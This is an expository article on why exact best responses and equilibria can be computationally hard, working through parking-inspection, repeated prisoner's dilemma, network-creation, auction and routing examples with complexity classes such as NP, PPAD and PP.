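# Games Played by Heuristics: Why Exact Best Responses Can Be Too Hard to Compute, and How Players Are Modelled Instead

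## What must a player compute to play a best response?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people do. Economists use it to analyse auctions, bargaining, traffic and price competition, usually assuming that each player chooses the best available reply to the others' choices. In many games, nobody knows a fast procedure for finding that reply. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have therefore proposed models of players who instead use rules of thumb, a few steps of reasoning, or trial and error. Judging these models requires knowing what the exact calculation involves, which a two-by-two game is enough to show.

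### A game small enough to write down

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. For example, a driver parks in a street and decides whether to buy a ticket for €2 or risk a €10 fine. An inspector decides whether to walk down the street, which costs her €1 in effort and earns her a €4 bonus if she finds an unticketed car. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

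| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver pays** | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Driver does not pay** | −10, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player using a pure strategy chooses one action for certain. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as a three-in-four chance of paying each day. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the other players' given strategies.

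Suppose the driver believes that the inspector checks with probability 0.3. Paying yields −2 whether or not she checks. Not paying yields 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so his best response is to pay. If he puts the probability at 0.1, not paying yields −1 and becomes the best response. The switch comes at 0.2, where both actions and every mixture of them yield −2. He never has to search through the mixtures, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure actions and cannot exceed the best of them. If he has *m* actions and the other players have *k* possible combinations of actions, the calculation takes *m* × *k* multiplications, some additions, and one pass through the *m* totals to find the largest.

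A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. No cell of the parking table is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to switch. If the driver pays, the inspector prefers to stay away; if she stays away, he prefers not to pay; if he doesn't pay, she prefers to check; and if she checks, he prefers to pay. The game does have an equilibrium in which both players mix. When the driver skips payment with probability *q*, checking earns the inspector 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1. Staying away earns her zero, so she is indifferent when *q* is 1/4. The driver, as above, is indifferent when she checks one day in five. At those two probabilities, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the other's payoffs. John Nash showed in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium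 if players may mix.

### Predicting, replying, and solving for equilibrium

The parking example involved three separate tasks. The first was prediction, where the driver needed a figure for how often the inspector checks. The second was the reply, where he found the action that does best against that figure. The third was finding the equilibrium, the pair of probabilities that are best responses to each other, which required both players' payoffs.

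Textbook analysis tends to run these tasks together because it takes the prediction from the equilibrium. The driver expects a check one day in five because that is the inspector's equilibrium rate. But a driver who has parked there for a year can estimate the rate by counting visits. He then only has to multiply and compare, without considering what the inspector wants. The distinction matters because the tasks differ in difficulty. When the whole payoff table is written out, replying to a known prediction is trivial, even with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, while finding an equilibrium of the same table can be too hard for any known fast method.

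### When the strategies are too many to list

A best response is harder to compute when the payoff table is too large to write down. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the lone cooperator earns nothing. If they play only once, defecting is the best response to anything the other player does. If they play *n* rounds and see each other's earlier moves, a strategy must specify what to do after every possible history of play.

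Before round 1 there is one situation to plan for. Before round 2 there are two, since the opponent may have cooperated or defected. The number doubles each round, which makes $2^n - 1$ situations over $n$ rounds. A plan picks one of two moves for each situation, so there are $2^{2^n-1}$ plans. That is 8 for two rounds, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. For ten rounds it is $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits. Neyman remarks that for a hundred rounds, the number has more decimal digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

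This count covers only plans that react to the opponent's moves, which Neyman calls reduced strategies. Plans that also react to the player's own past moves number about two million for three rounds, but the extra ones add no new ways to play. A plan already determines the player's own moves given the opponent's, so two plans that differ only in how they respond to moves the player would never make lead to the same play against every opponent.

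Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, infers from the count that finding a best response is "potentially" difficult, and observes that people rely on simple rules such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The word "potentially" is needed because a huge number of strategies does not by itself make the best one hard to find. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat for ten rounds. In each round the opponent is about to either cooperate or defect, so the player can work backwards from the last round with only two cases to consider each time. In the last round the player should defect, for 5 points if the opponent is about to cooperate and 1 if not. With two rounds left and a cooperative opponent, cooperating now brings 3 + 5 = 8 and defecting brings 5 + 1 = 6, so the player cooperates. Carrying on in this way takes about forty small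 sums and finds the best of the $2^{1023}$ plans, which is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round, for a total of 32 points.

Other opponents allow no such shortcut. In a game of 200 rounds, an opponent might have a list of conditions on 100 true-or-false variables, each of the form "variable 4 is true, or variable 17 is false, or variable 60 is true". For the first 100 rounds the opponent always cooperates and reads each of the player's moves as the setting of one variable, with cooperation for true and defection for false. If the settings meet every condition, the opponent cooperates for the remaining 100 rounds, and otherwise it defects for all of them. A player who meets the conditions can earn at least 300 + 500 = 800 points, while one who does not earns at most 500 + 100 = 600. Computing a best response to this opponent therefore also determines whether any settings meet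 all the conditions, a problem for which no fast general method is known.

The opponent's rule fits on a page or two, but the full plan it describes has $2^{200}-1$ entries. Given the whole list, the player could find a best response by working backward through it in time proportional to its length, which is far too long for anyone to finish. Computer scientists call a game succinctly represented when a short rule or program gives the payoffs in place of a table. Whether a best response is hard to compute depends on how long the calculation takes relative to the length of that short description.

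### What "hard" means

In formal work, a calculation usually counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If a method takes $n^2$ steps, doubling the input length from 50 to 100 quadruples the work. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the same change multiplies the work by about a million billion.

For many problems, checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one seems hard. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a given group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. NP is the class of yes-or-no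 problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. Whether the two are the same is an open question.

A reduction is a quick method for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. The construction of the 200-round opponent is a reduction that turns a list of conditions into a prisoner's dilemma. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. It is then at least as hard as all of them, and no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP. Deciding whether a list of conditions like the opponent's can all be satisfied, a problem known as 3-SAT, is NP-hard, so computing a best response is NP-hard too.

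Showing that a problem is NP-hard does not show that solving it takes exponential time. The exponential-time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, held that the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT must grow in proportion to the number of variables, but it is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a refutation that OpenAI announced in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. The new running times still grow faster than any polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that in practice such algorithms will never beat the search methods that existing solvers use.

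NP-hardness suits questions that might have the answer "no". It fits the search for an equilibrium badly, since Nash's theorem guarantees that there is one to find. Halpern notes that if finding one were NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), then NP would equal coNP. In other words, "no" answers would be as easy to check as "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt. Two other classes cover searches that cannot come up empty:

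- PLS, for polynomial local search, contains problems that one can solve by repeated improvement. Think of a walker in fog on a landscape with finitely many spots, who steps to a higher neighbouring spot whenever there is one. The walk must end, and any spot with no higher neighbour counts as a solution, but there may be exponentially many steps on the way.
- PPAD, for polynomial parity argument (directed), contains problems that one can solve by following a path. A short program describes an enormous network of one-way links, with at most one link into each point and one out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where some path starts or stops. One must exist, though it may lie exponentially far along.

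Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in NP and PPAD have no polynomial-time method. Halpern adds that the hardest PPAD problems are probably easier than NP-complete problems. Neither claim has been proved.

All of these results concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, an NP-hard problem has no method that is fast on *every* instance, but typical instances, or the particular one someone needs to solve, may still be easy. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Halpern gives the example of choosing the winning bids in an auction where bidders may bid on bundles of goods, which is NP-complete, although some algorithms seem to do it well in practice. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, urge social scientists to look beyond worst-case measures for this kind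 of reason. Computing a best response is NP-hard for the class of opponents with a short rule, which includes both tit for tat and the opponent with the list of conditions, but against tit for tat it takes forty sums.

### Simon's objection

The case against optimisation is older than this vocabulary, most of which dates from the 1970s or later. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon attacked the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his alternatives, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. Simon listed what this requires: a definite payoff for each possible outcome, a complete and consistent ordering of outcomes, and either certainty about what follows from each action or exact probabilities. He claimed "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He did not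 prove anything about how long the computation must take, and he conceded that the unconscious might be better at it than introspection suggests.

Simon's alternative begins with a cruder payoff, in which outcomes are either satisfactory or not and the dividing line is the person's aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set that level at 15,000 dollars and take the first offer above it. Simon grants that 25,000 is better than 16,000, but offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also works out the optimal policy. The right acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect from refusing and pricing optimally afterwards, so the calculation runs backwards from the last day, just as it did against tit for tat. It also requires nearly complete information about the probability of every future offer. A seller without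 that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. More generally, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are not, which helps ensure that the search finds something acceptable.

Simon's chess example is closer to a game in the technical sense. A player looks for a move that leads to clearly won positions whatever the opponent does, and stops when he finds one, because he needs only a good move, not the best. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There are roughly $10^{24}$ legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight a side, but he had to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are thin evidence, and he calls the whole scheme "casual empiricism" and doesn't test how often people choose this way. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), his earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, also mentions a risk that matters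 more in games than in house sales. An attacker who stops calculating early may have misjudged some positions, and the defender's task is to find those.

Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing* a year later. Most later work uses the term "bounded rationality", which first appeared in 1957, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024).

A heuristic is a procedure that selects an action with limited information or computation and does not guarantee a best response. The house seller uses one. So does a driver who roughly guesses that the inspector comes "about once a week", even if he then calculates the best reply to that guess exactly. A heuristic can still do well. Tit for tat, playing ten rounds against itself, earns 30 points, while a best response earns 32. But against the opponent with the list of conditions, tit for tat cooperates for the first 100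 rounds, which sets every variable to true. It ends with 600 points if that setting meets the conditions and 399 if it does not. If any setting meets them, a best response earns at least 800.

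## When is an exact best response hard to compute?

The opponent with the list of conditions was designed to make the best response hard to compute. Computing a best response can also be hard in games with simple, natural payoffs, even when the player knows exactly what everyone else will do.

### Choosing whom to link to

In *On a network creation game* (2003), Fabrikant, Luthra and colleagues modelled networks built by self-interested players. Each player is a node in the network and can buy links to other nodes at a price of α each. As Albers, Eilts and colleagues describe the game in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*, a player wants to minimise what she pays for links plus the sum of her distances to all the other nodes. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, whoever paid for those links.

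Suppose a newcomer wants to join six computers that form a ring. Each link costs 1.5, and the six will not change their links.

| Newcomer links to | Cost of links | Sum of distances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1.5 | 1+2+2+3+3+4 = 15 | 16.5 |
| Two neighbours | 3 | 1+1+2+2+3+3 = 12 | 15 |
| Two on opposite sides | 3 | 1+1+2+2+2+2 = 10 | 13 |
| Every second computer | 4.5 | 1+1+1+2+2+2 = 9 | 13.5 |
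| All six | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Two opposite links are the best response, and the reason carries over to any network of *n* nodes when α lies between 1 and 2. If some node is three or more steps away, a direct link to it saves at least 2 in distance and costs less than 2. A best response therefore leaves no node more than two steps away. Let S be the set of nodes she links to and |S| its size. Each node in S costs her α + 1 and each of the others costs her 2, so her total is

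$$(\alpha+1)|S| + 2(n-|S|) = 2n + (\alpha-1)|S|.$$

Since α is greater than 1, she wants as few links as possible, provided that every node is either in S or next to a node in S. A set with this property is called a dominating set. In the ring, each link covers one computer and its two neighbours, so six computers need two links, and the cost is 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 13.

The newcomer's best response is thus to link to a smallest dominating set of the existing network. The lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) prove that she can achieve a cost of 2n + (α − 1)k or less exactly when the network has a dominating set of *k* nodes or fewer. A smallest dominating set is easy to find in a ring, but finding one in a general network is NP-hard.

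The list of conditions on 100 true-or-false variables shows why. Each variable becomes a trio of nodes, all linked to each other, with one "true" node, one "false" node and one spare. Each condition becomes one node, linked to the three nodes that would satisfy it. For example, the node for "variable 4 is true, or variable 17 is false, or variable 60 is true" is linked to the "true" nodes of variables 4 and 60 and the "false" node of variable 17. The spare nodes have no links outside their own trios, so the newcomer needs at least one link into each trio, or at least 100 in total. Exactly 100 links are enough only if she can pick one node per trio so that every condition's node is next to one she picked. Her picks then give a setting of the variables that meets every condition. With 400 conditions, the network has 700 nodes. Her lowest possible cost is 1,450 if some setting meets all the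 conditions, and at least 1,450.5 if none does.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard here, but a player may lose little by missing it. When α is 1.5, a newcomer who links to every node has a cost of 2.5*n*, while the best response always costs more than 2*n*. Her cost is therefore less than a quarter above the minimum, though she has computed nothing, and players who adjust one link at a time can do better.

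### Opponents with a few internal states

In repeated games, the difficulty depends on how the player learns of the opponent's strategy. Economists often represent that strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

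Against a single automaton, the player can draw a map with a point for each state and an arrow for each move she could make there, labelled with her payoff. If the game never ends and she cares about her average payoff per round, her best response is to reach the loop with the highest average and stay on it. Against tit for tat, the loop of constant cooperation earns 3 per round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 for an average of 2.5, and constant defection earns 1. A computer can find the best loop in time polynomial in the number of states.

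A player facing several opponents has to keep track of the combination of states the opponents are in. Ten opponents with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is hard otherwise. Three opponents with *m* states each have $m^3$ combinations, which is polynomial in *m*, but the exponent grows with the number of opponents.

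The prisoner's dilemma opponent with the list of conditions is hard to answer, even though Gilboa's result makes a single opponent easy, because Gilboa measures difficulty against the size of the opponent's automaton. That opponent has a short program but needs an enormous automaton, because he must remember which conditions the player's moves have met so far, and there can be exponentially many combinations. When difficulty is measured against the program instead, even a fast-running program can be hard to answer. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (2017), computing a best response is NP-complete when the opponent's strategy runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds.

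Best responses to small automata become hard to compute again if the player does not know which automaton she faces. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, studied a two-player game in which the opponent draws an automaton at random from a known distribution. He showed that neither finding a best response nor checking a proposed one can be done in polynomial time.

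Suppose the opponent picks at random one of 400 automata, one for each condition in the earlier list. For the first 100 rounds, they all behave like the opponent in the 200-round game. After that, an automaton cooperates for ever if the settings the player chose meet its condition and defects for ever if they don't. It needs only about 200 states, because it just counts rounds and remembers whether its condition has been met. From round 101 the player should always defect, which earns her 5 per round against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Her expected long-run average is therefore 1 plus 4 times the share of conditions she met, so computing her best response would show whether any setting meets them all. The complete description of the opponent has some 80,000 states, which a computer could easily store. The problem is hard because the player must choose 100 moves to suit 400 possible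 machines at once, and she can't learn which machine she faces until she has made those moves. Tossing a coin in each of the first 100 rounds would meet seven in eight of the conditions on average, for an expected payoff of 4.5 out of a possible 5.

Ben-Porath also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the player knows in advance how many automata the opponent might be using, for example because his automata cannot exceed a certain size. This remains true if she is also unsure of the payoffs. If there are two possible automata with 200 states each, she has to track at most 40,000 pairs of states.

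A limit on the number of states in the player's own automaton can also make a best response hard to compute. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, report Christos Papadimitriou's 1992 result that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best-response problem under such a limit is efficiently solvable only when the limit is at least the size of the opponent's automaton.

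### Bidding in many auctions at once

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her. She then wins whenever the highest competing bid is below that value and loses whenever it is above. Suppose that many items are sold in separate, simultaneous second-price auctions, and that any bundle is worth the sum of its items to her. Her total profit is then the sum of her profits in each auction, so bidding her true value for every item is a best response to anything the others do.

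This stops working when items are worth more or less together than separately. Suppose a traveller needs one hotel room, which is worth 10 to her, and two rooms are on sale in separate auctions. In each auction, the highest rival bid is independently 2 or 6 with equal probability. If she bids 10 for both rooms, she always wins both, pays 8 on average and uses only one, so her profit is 2. If she bids 10 for one room and nothing for the other, her average profit is 10 − 4 = 6. If she bids 4 for both, she gets at least one room three times in four and pays 2 on average, for an average profit of 5.5. If a room is worth only 7 to her, bidding high for one room earns 3 on average and bidding 4 for both earns 3.25, so bidding 4 for both becomes the best response.

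With two auctions and independent rivals, this is a short calculation. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) shows how hard it becomes when the same rivals compete in many auctions, which makes the prices correlated. One of the paper's constructions again starts from a list of conditions, with one item for each condition and one rival for each variable. Each rival tosses a fair coin to set his variable to true or false, then bids 1 on every item whose condition his variable satisfies and 0 on the rest. An item is therefore free exactly when the random setting of the variables fails its condition.

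The bidder wants a single item, which is worth a shade under 1.75 to her, and only two plans make sense:

- She can bid high on one item. She always gets it, and pays 1 unless all three of its variables came out the wrong way, which happens one time in eight. Her profit is about 1.75 − 0.875 = 0.875.
- She can bid low on everything. She then gets an item, free of charge, whenever the setting fails at least one condition. Her profit is about 1.75 times the share of settings that do so.

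The low bids are better unless more than half of all possible settings meet every condition on the list. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ settings. Deciding whether a majority of them pass is complete for a class called PP, which contains NP and which Cai and Papadimitriou place far above it. They concluded that finding one bidder's best response, or checking that a given bid is best, is PP-hard even when she knows all the other bidders' strategies.

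The newcomer to the network could work out the cost of any set of links quickly, but had too many sets to search. The bidder has only two plans to compare, but cannot work out the exact profit of one of them. She could estimate it by simulating the coin tosses 10,000 times, which would usually give her the share to within a percentage point. If the share is so close to half that she picks the wrong plan, the two plans earn almost the same.

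Estimates do not help with every auction. Suppose each item is a broadcasting licence that reaches certain towns, every town is worth 2 to the bidder, and rivals push the price of every licence up to about 1. She gains by reaching every town, so her best response is to buy the smallest set of licences that covers them all. Finding that set is as hard as finding a smallest dominating set. Cai and Papadimitriou used a construction of this kind to prove that even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to find, although they allow each bidder a shortfall of at most 0.07 per cent. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) shows that a single bidder's best response can be hard to approximate even when every combination of rival bids is listed in full, which removes the need to count anything.

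In all these examples, the items are worth less together than separately, because a second room adds nothing and two licences may reach the same town. Economists consider such values well behaved. The bidder's problem is even harder when items are worth more together, as a left and a right boot are.

### Generalised chess

A chess player usually looks for the move that is best against a perfect opponent, so predicting the opponent's play and choosing a reply are a single calculation. In principle, the player can work backwards from checkmate, which is a loss for the checkmated player. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Repeating this step settles every position, including the first. But even the sixteen moves that Simon considered allow about $10^{24}$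 lines of play, and a full game is many times longer.

These large numbers don't prove that chess has no polynomial-time method, because the ordinary board has a fixed size. Chess on 64 squares has finitely many positions, so a big enough table could hold the answer for each one. Theorists therefore study chess on *n* by *n* boards and ask how the time needed to solve a position increases with *n*. They also drop the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a forced win may take exponentially many moves. This generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. According to a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, it follows that no polynomial-time method exists. The hardness of dominating sets depends on P and NP being different, but this result holds whether or not P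 equals NP. The post also suggests that principles and heuristics may capture much of what happens in chess, though part of it will remain hard.

### Opponents that no program can answer

For each opponent so far, some program would find a best response if it had enough time. In games that repeat forever, there may be no such program. Every finite automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but finding it may require a more powerful machine. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that letting players use any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, doesn't solve this problem. In a large class of repeated games in which later rounds count for less, including the prisoner's dilemma, some opponents follow a program to which no program is a best response.

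Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, proved a similar result for players who care about their long-run average payoff. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, their method produces the following opponent. All possible computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round $2^t$ (rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on), the opponent treats the player's move as an answer to the question of what program *t* does when it runs on its own number. The right answer is to cooperate if the program stops and prints 0, and to defect if it stops and prints anything else. If it never stops, either answer will do. The opponent does not know the answers in advance, so he checks them by running each program a little longer every round. He cooperates until he finds a wrong answer, and from then on he always defects.

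The questions become so rare that they do not affect the long-run average. A player who answers all of them correctly can defect in the other rounds and average 5, the highest payoff in the game, so a best response exists. A player who gives one wrong answer is eventually caught and averages 1.

No program can answer them all correctly. Suppose a program P did. Let Q be a program that takes a number *t*, runs P on question *t*, and prints 1 if P answers "cooperate" and 0 if it answers "defect". Let *k* be Q's own number. If P answers "cooperate" to question *k*, then Q prints 1 when run on *k*, so the right answer was "defect". If P answers "defect", Q prints 0, so the right answer was "cooperate". P is wrong in both cases, so every program averages at most 1 against this opponent, even though 5 is available.

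Dargaj and Simonsen also showed that a player can face such an opponent exactly when some outcome of a single round pays her more than her best reply to the other player's most damaging move. This condition holds in the prisoner's dilemma and nearly every other game of interest, and it can be checked in one pass through the payoff table. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because every move has a reply that wins, so a player who knows the opponent's program can run it to find his next move and then beat it.

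All this requires a game that never ends. If a game has a known last round, a program can always list every plan and pick the best, however long that takes.

### What keeps a problem easy

As tit for tat showed, a huge number of possibilities need not make a problem hard. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel gives the example of nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim with moderately large heaps has more possible moves than chess, yet its winning strategy is very simple. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and moves so that every column contains an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the rows are 011, 101 and 111. The last column has three 1s, so the player takes one counter from the heap of 7, which leaves 011, 101 and 110. The opponent's next move must make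 some column odd, and the first player can then make every column even again. Three heaps of a million counters each have about $10^{18}$ positions, but the calculation involves only 20 columns.

Nim is easy because a short rule replaces the search. The other easy cases need no search because the player can settle one part of her choice without knowing the rest. A bidder who values a bundle at the sum of its items' values can treat each auction separately. A player facing tit for tat can treat all histories after which it makes the same next move as one case.

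Whether a best response in the network game is easy to compute depends on the link price α and the shape of the network. If α is below 1, a direct link always costs less than the distance it saves, so the newcomer links to everyone. If α exceeds $n^2$ and the network is connected, a second link never saves enough distance to justify its price, so she only has to compare the *n* possible single links. If α is between 1 and 2, she can still find a best response quickly when the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops. She starts from a tip. To bring it within two steps, she must link either to the tip or to its only neighbour, and the neighbour is at least as useful because it may also be next to other nodes. So she links to the neighbour, crosses off the nodes now within two steps, and works inward in the same way. This shortcut doesn't work on the network built from the list of conditions,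 because linking to a variable's "true" node helps with some conditions and linking to its "false" node helps with others. She cannot tell which is better until she has decided about the other variables, and those decisions depend on this one.

The prices at which a best response is hard to compute differ between related games. In *Strategic Network Creation for Enabling Greedy Routing* (2024), when any two players are at distance 1 or 2, finding a best response takes polynomial time for α up to 1/2 and is NP-hard for larger α. In *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (2025), where players want many others within two steps, the problem is NP-complete at every positive price.

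Exact best responses can sometimes be computed even when the problem is NP-hard. *Locality-based Network Creation Games* (2016) describes experiments with another NP-hard version of the game, in which a player cares about her distance to the farthest player she can see. To find her best response, the experimenters tried each possible value *h* for that distance, linked every pair of nodes at most *h* − 1 steps apart, and solved the resulting dominating-set problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. This let them compute exact best responses in networks too large to try every set of links.

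## How hard is it for everyone to best-respond at once?

When a payoff table fits on paper, each player can find a best response to the others by multiplying payoffs by probabilities and comparing the totals. An equilibrium is harder to find because every player's strategy must be a best response to the others' at the same time. In the parking game, both players clearly had to use both of their actions, so two short equations were enough to find the equilibrium. In a larger table, the hard part is working out which actions each player uses, and therefore which equations to write.

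In a two-player game with 20 actions each, an equilibrium is routine to compute once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability. All the actions a player uses must give the same expected payoff, which yields a set of linear equations, and no unused action may give a higher one. But each player has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ possible sets of actions, so there are about $10^{12}$ pairs of sets to check. At a million pairs a second, a computer would need about thirteen days to check them all. With 50 actions each, it would need about three million times the age of the universe.

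Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, don't require this search. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, recall that these games reduce to linear programming, which has been known since 1979 to be solvable in polynomial time. They then explain why nobody has found a polynomial-time method for two-player games in general.

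### Following a path to an equilibrium

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published a better method than trying every pair, which is to bribe one player and then gradually withdraw the bribe. Suppose the city pays the driver a €5 bonus for buying a ticket. He always buys one and the inspector stays away, which is an equilibrium of the altered game. This remains an equilibrium as the bonus falls to €2, where a driver who expects no checks is indifferent between paying and not paying. The bonus then stays at €2 while he skips payment more and more often, until he skips one day in four and the inspector becomes indifferent between checking and staying away. The bonus can now fall again, as long as she checks often enough to keep him indifferent, which with a bonus of *b* means a probability of (2 − *b*)/10. When the bonus reaches zero, she checks one day in five and he skips payment one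 day in four, which is the equilibrium of the original game.

In a bigger game the path has more turns, and the bonus may rise as well as fall. The path still never forks (ties need a little extra care), and a short calculation gives each stretch from the one before. The path must end at an equilibrium, but in some games the number of stretches is exponential in the number of actions.

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, the class of path-following problems, using a problem called End of the Line, which involves paths but no game. The points of its network are strings of *n* binary digits. One program computes the next point after any given point and another computes the previous one, and two points are linked only where the programs agree. One path is known to start at the string of zeros, and the task is to find another point where a path starts or stops. With 100 digits there are about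 $10^{30}$ points to search, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than exhaustive search.

### Games that do arithmetic

The Lemke–Howson path shows that finding a two-player equilibrium is no harder than End of the Line. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves the surprising converse for games with more than two players, that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as End of the Line. It does this by building games whose equilibria carry out a calculation.

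Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, describe one of the building blocks. Three players, A, B and C, each choose 0 or 1, and A and B choose 1 with probabilities *a* and *b*. C earns ½ for choosing 0 when A chooses 1, and earns 1 for choosing 1 when B chooses 1, so C compares *a*/2 with *b*. B earns 1 if her choice differs from C's. If *b* were greater than *a*/2, C would choose 1, B would prefer 0, and *b* would be 0, a contradiction. If *b* were less than *a*/2, C would choose 0, B would prefer 1, and *b* would be 1, again a contradiction. In equilibrium, then, *b* is exactly half of *a*, so the players together divide by two, although each only has to compare two numbers.

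Other blocks add, subtract, compare, and apply "and", "or" and "not". If the output of a chain of blocks feeds back into its input, the game is in equilibrium only when the output equals the input. Daskalakis and colleagues chose a calculation that traces the End of the Line network inside a cube and leaves a point unmoved only near the end of a path, so anyone who finds an equilibrium of the game has also found the end of a path. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it.

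The first version of the proof combined the many small players into a four-player game. Two teams soon brought the number down to three, and Chen and colleagues recall some hope that the two-player case would be different. A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, while some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. A key step of the earlier proofs also failed for two players. Chen and Deng avoided that step with a new construction and proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well.

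Finding strategies that are best responses to each other in a two-player game with *n* actions each stays PPAD-complete even if each player may fall short of a best response by $1/n^c$, for any fixed *c*. Adding a little random noise to the payoffs does not make the problem easy unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. An earlier result does give a polynomial-time method for two-player games whose payoffs are entirely random. The payoff tables used to prove hardness are carefully built, and nobody has shown that the tables economists write down resemble them.

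### When nobody randomises

A game may have no equilibrium without mixed strategies, as in the parking game. Given a full payoff table, we can check each cell to see whether such an equilibrium exists. Georg Gottlob, Gianluigi Greco and Francesco Scarcello proved in 2005 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for succinctly represented games, even under tight restrictions on whose actions affect whom.

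The list of conditions on 100 true-or-false variables can be turned into a simple game of this kind. One player sets each variable and earns nothing, whatever she does. Each condition gets a driver and an inspector, who also earn nothing if the three variable-setters have met the condition. If the condition fails, the two play the parking game. If some setting meets every condition, the variable-setters can adopt it and nobody gains by switching. Otherwise, at least one pair is always playing the parking game, where one of the two gains by switching. So the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the conditions have a solution, even though each player has only two actions and can easily find a best response. A mixed equilibrium is easy to write down. The variables can have any setting, and each pair whose condition fails plays with probabilities ¼ and ⅕.

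In some games a pure equilibrium always exists but is hard to find. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example with three drivers who travel from S to T through X or Y. The delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it.

| Road | One driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
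| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Ann starts on S–X–Y–T, Bob on S–X–T and Carol on S–Y–T, with delays of 9, 5 and 9. Carol switches to S–X–T, which cuts her delay to 8. Ann's delay is now 7, and she switches to S–Y–T, where it is 5. The delays are then 5, 6 and 6, and no one can shorten their own by switching routes alone.

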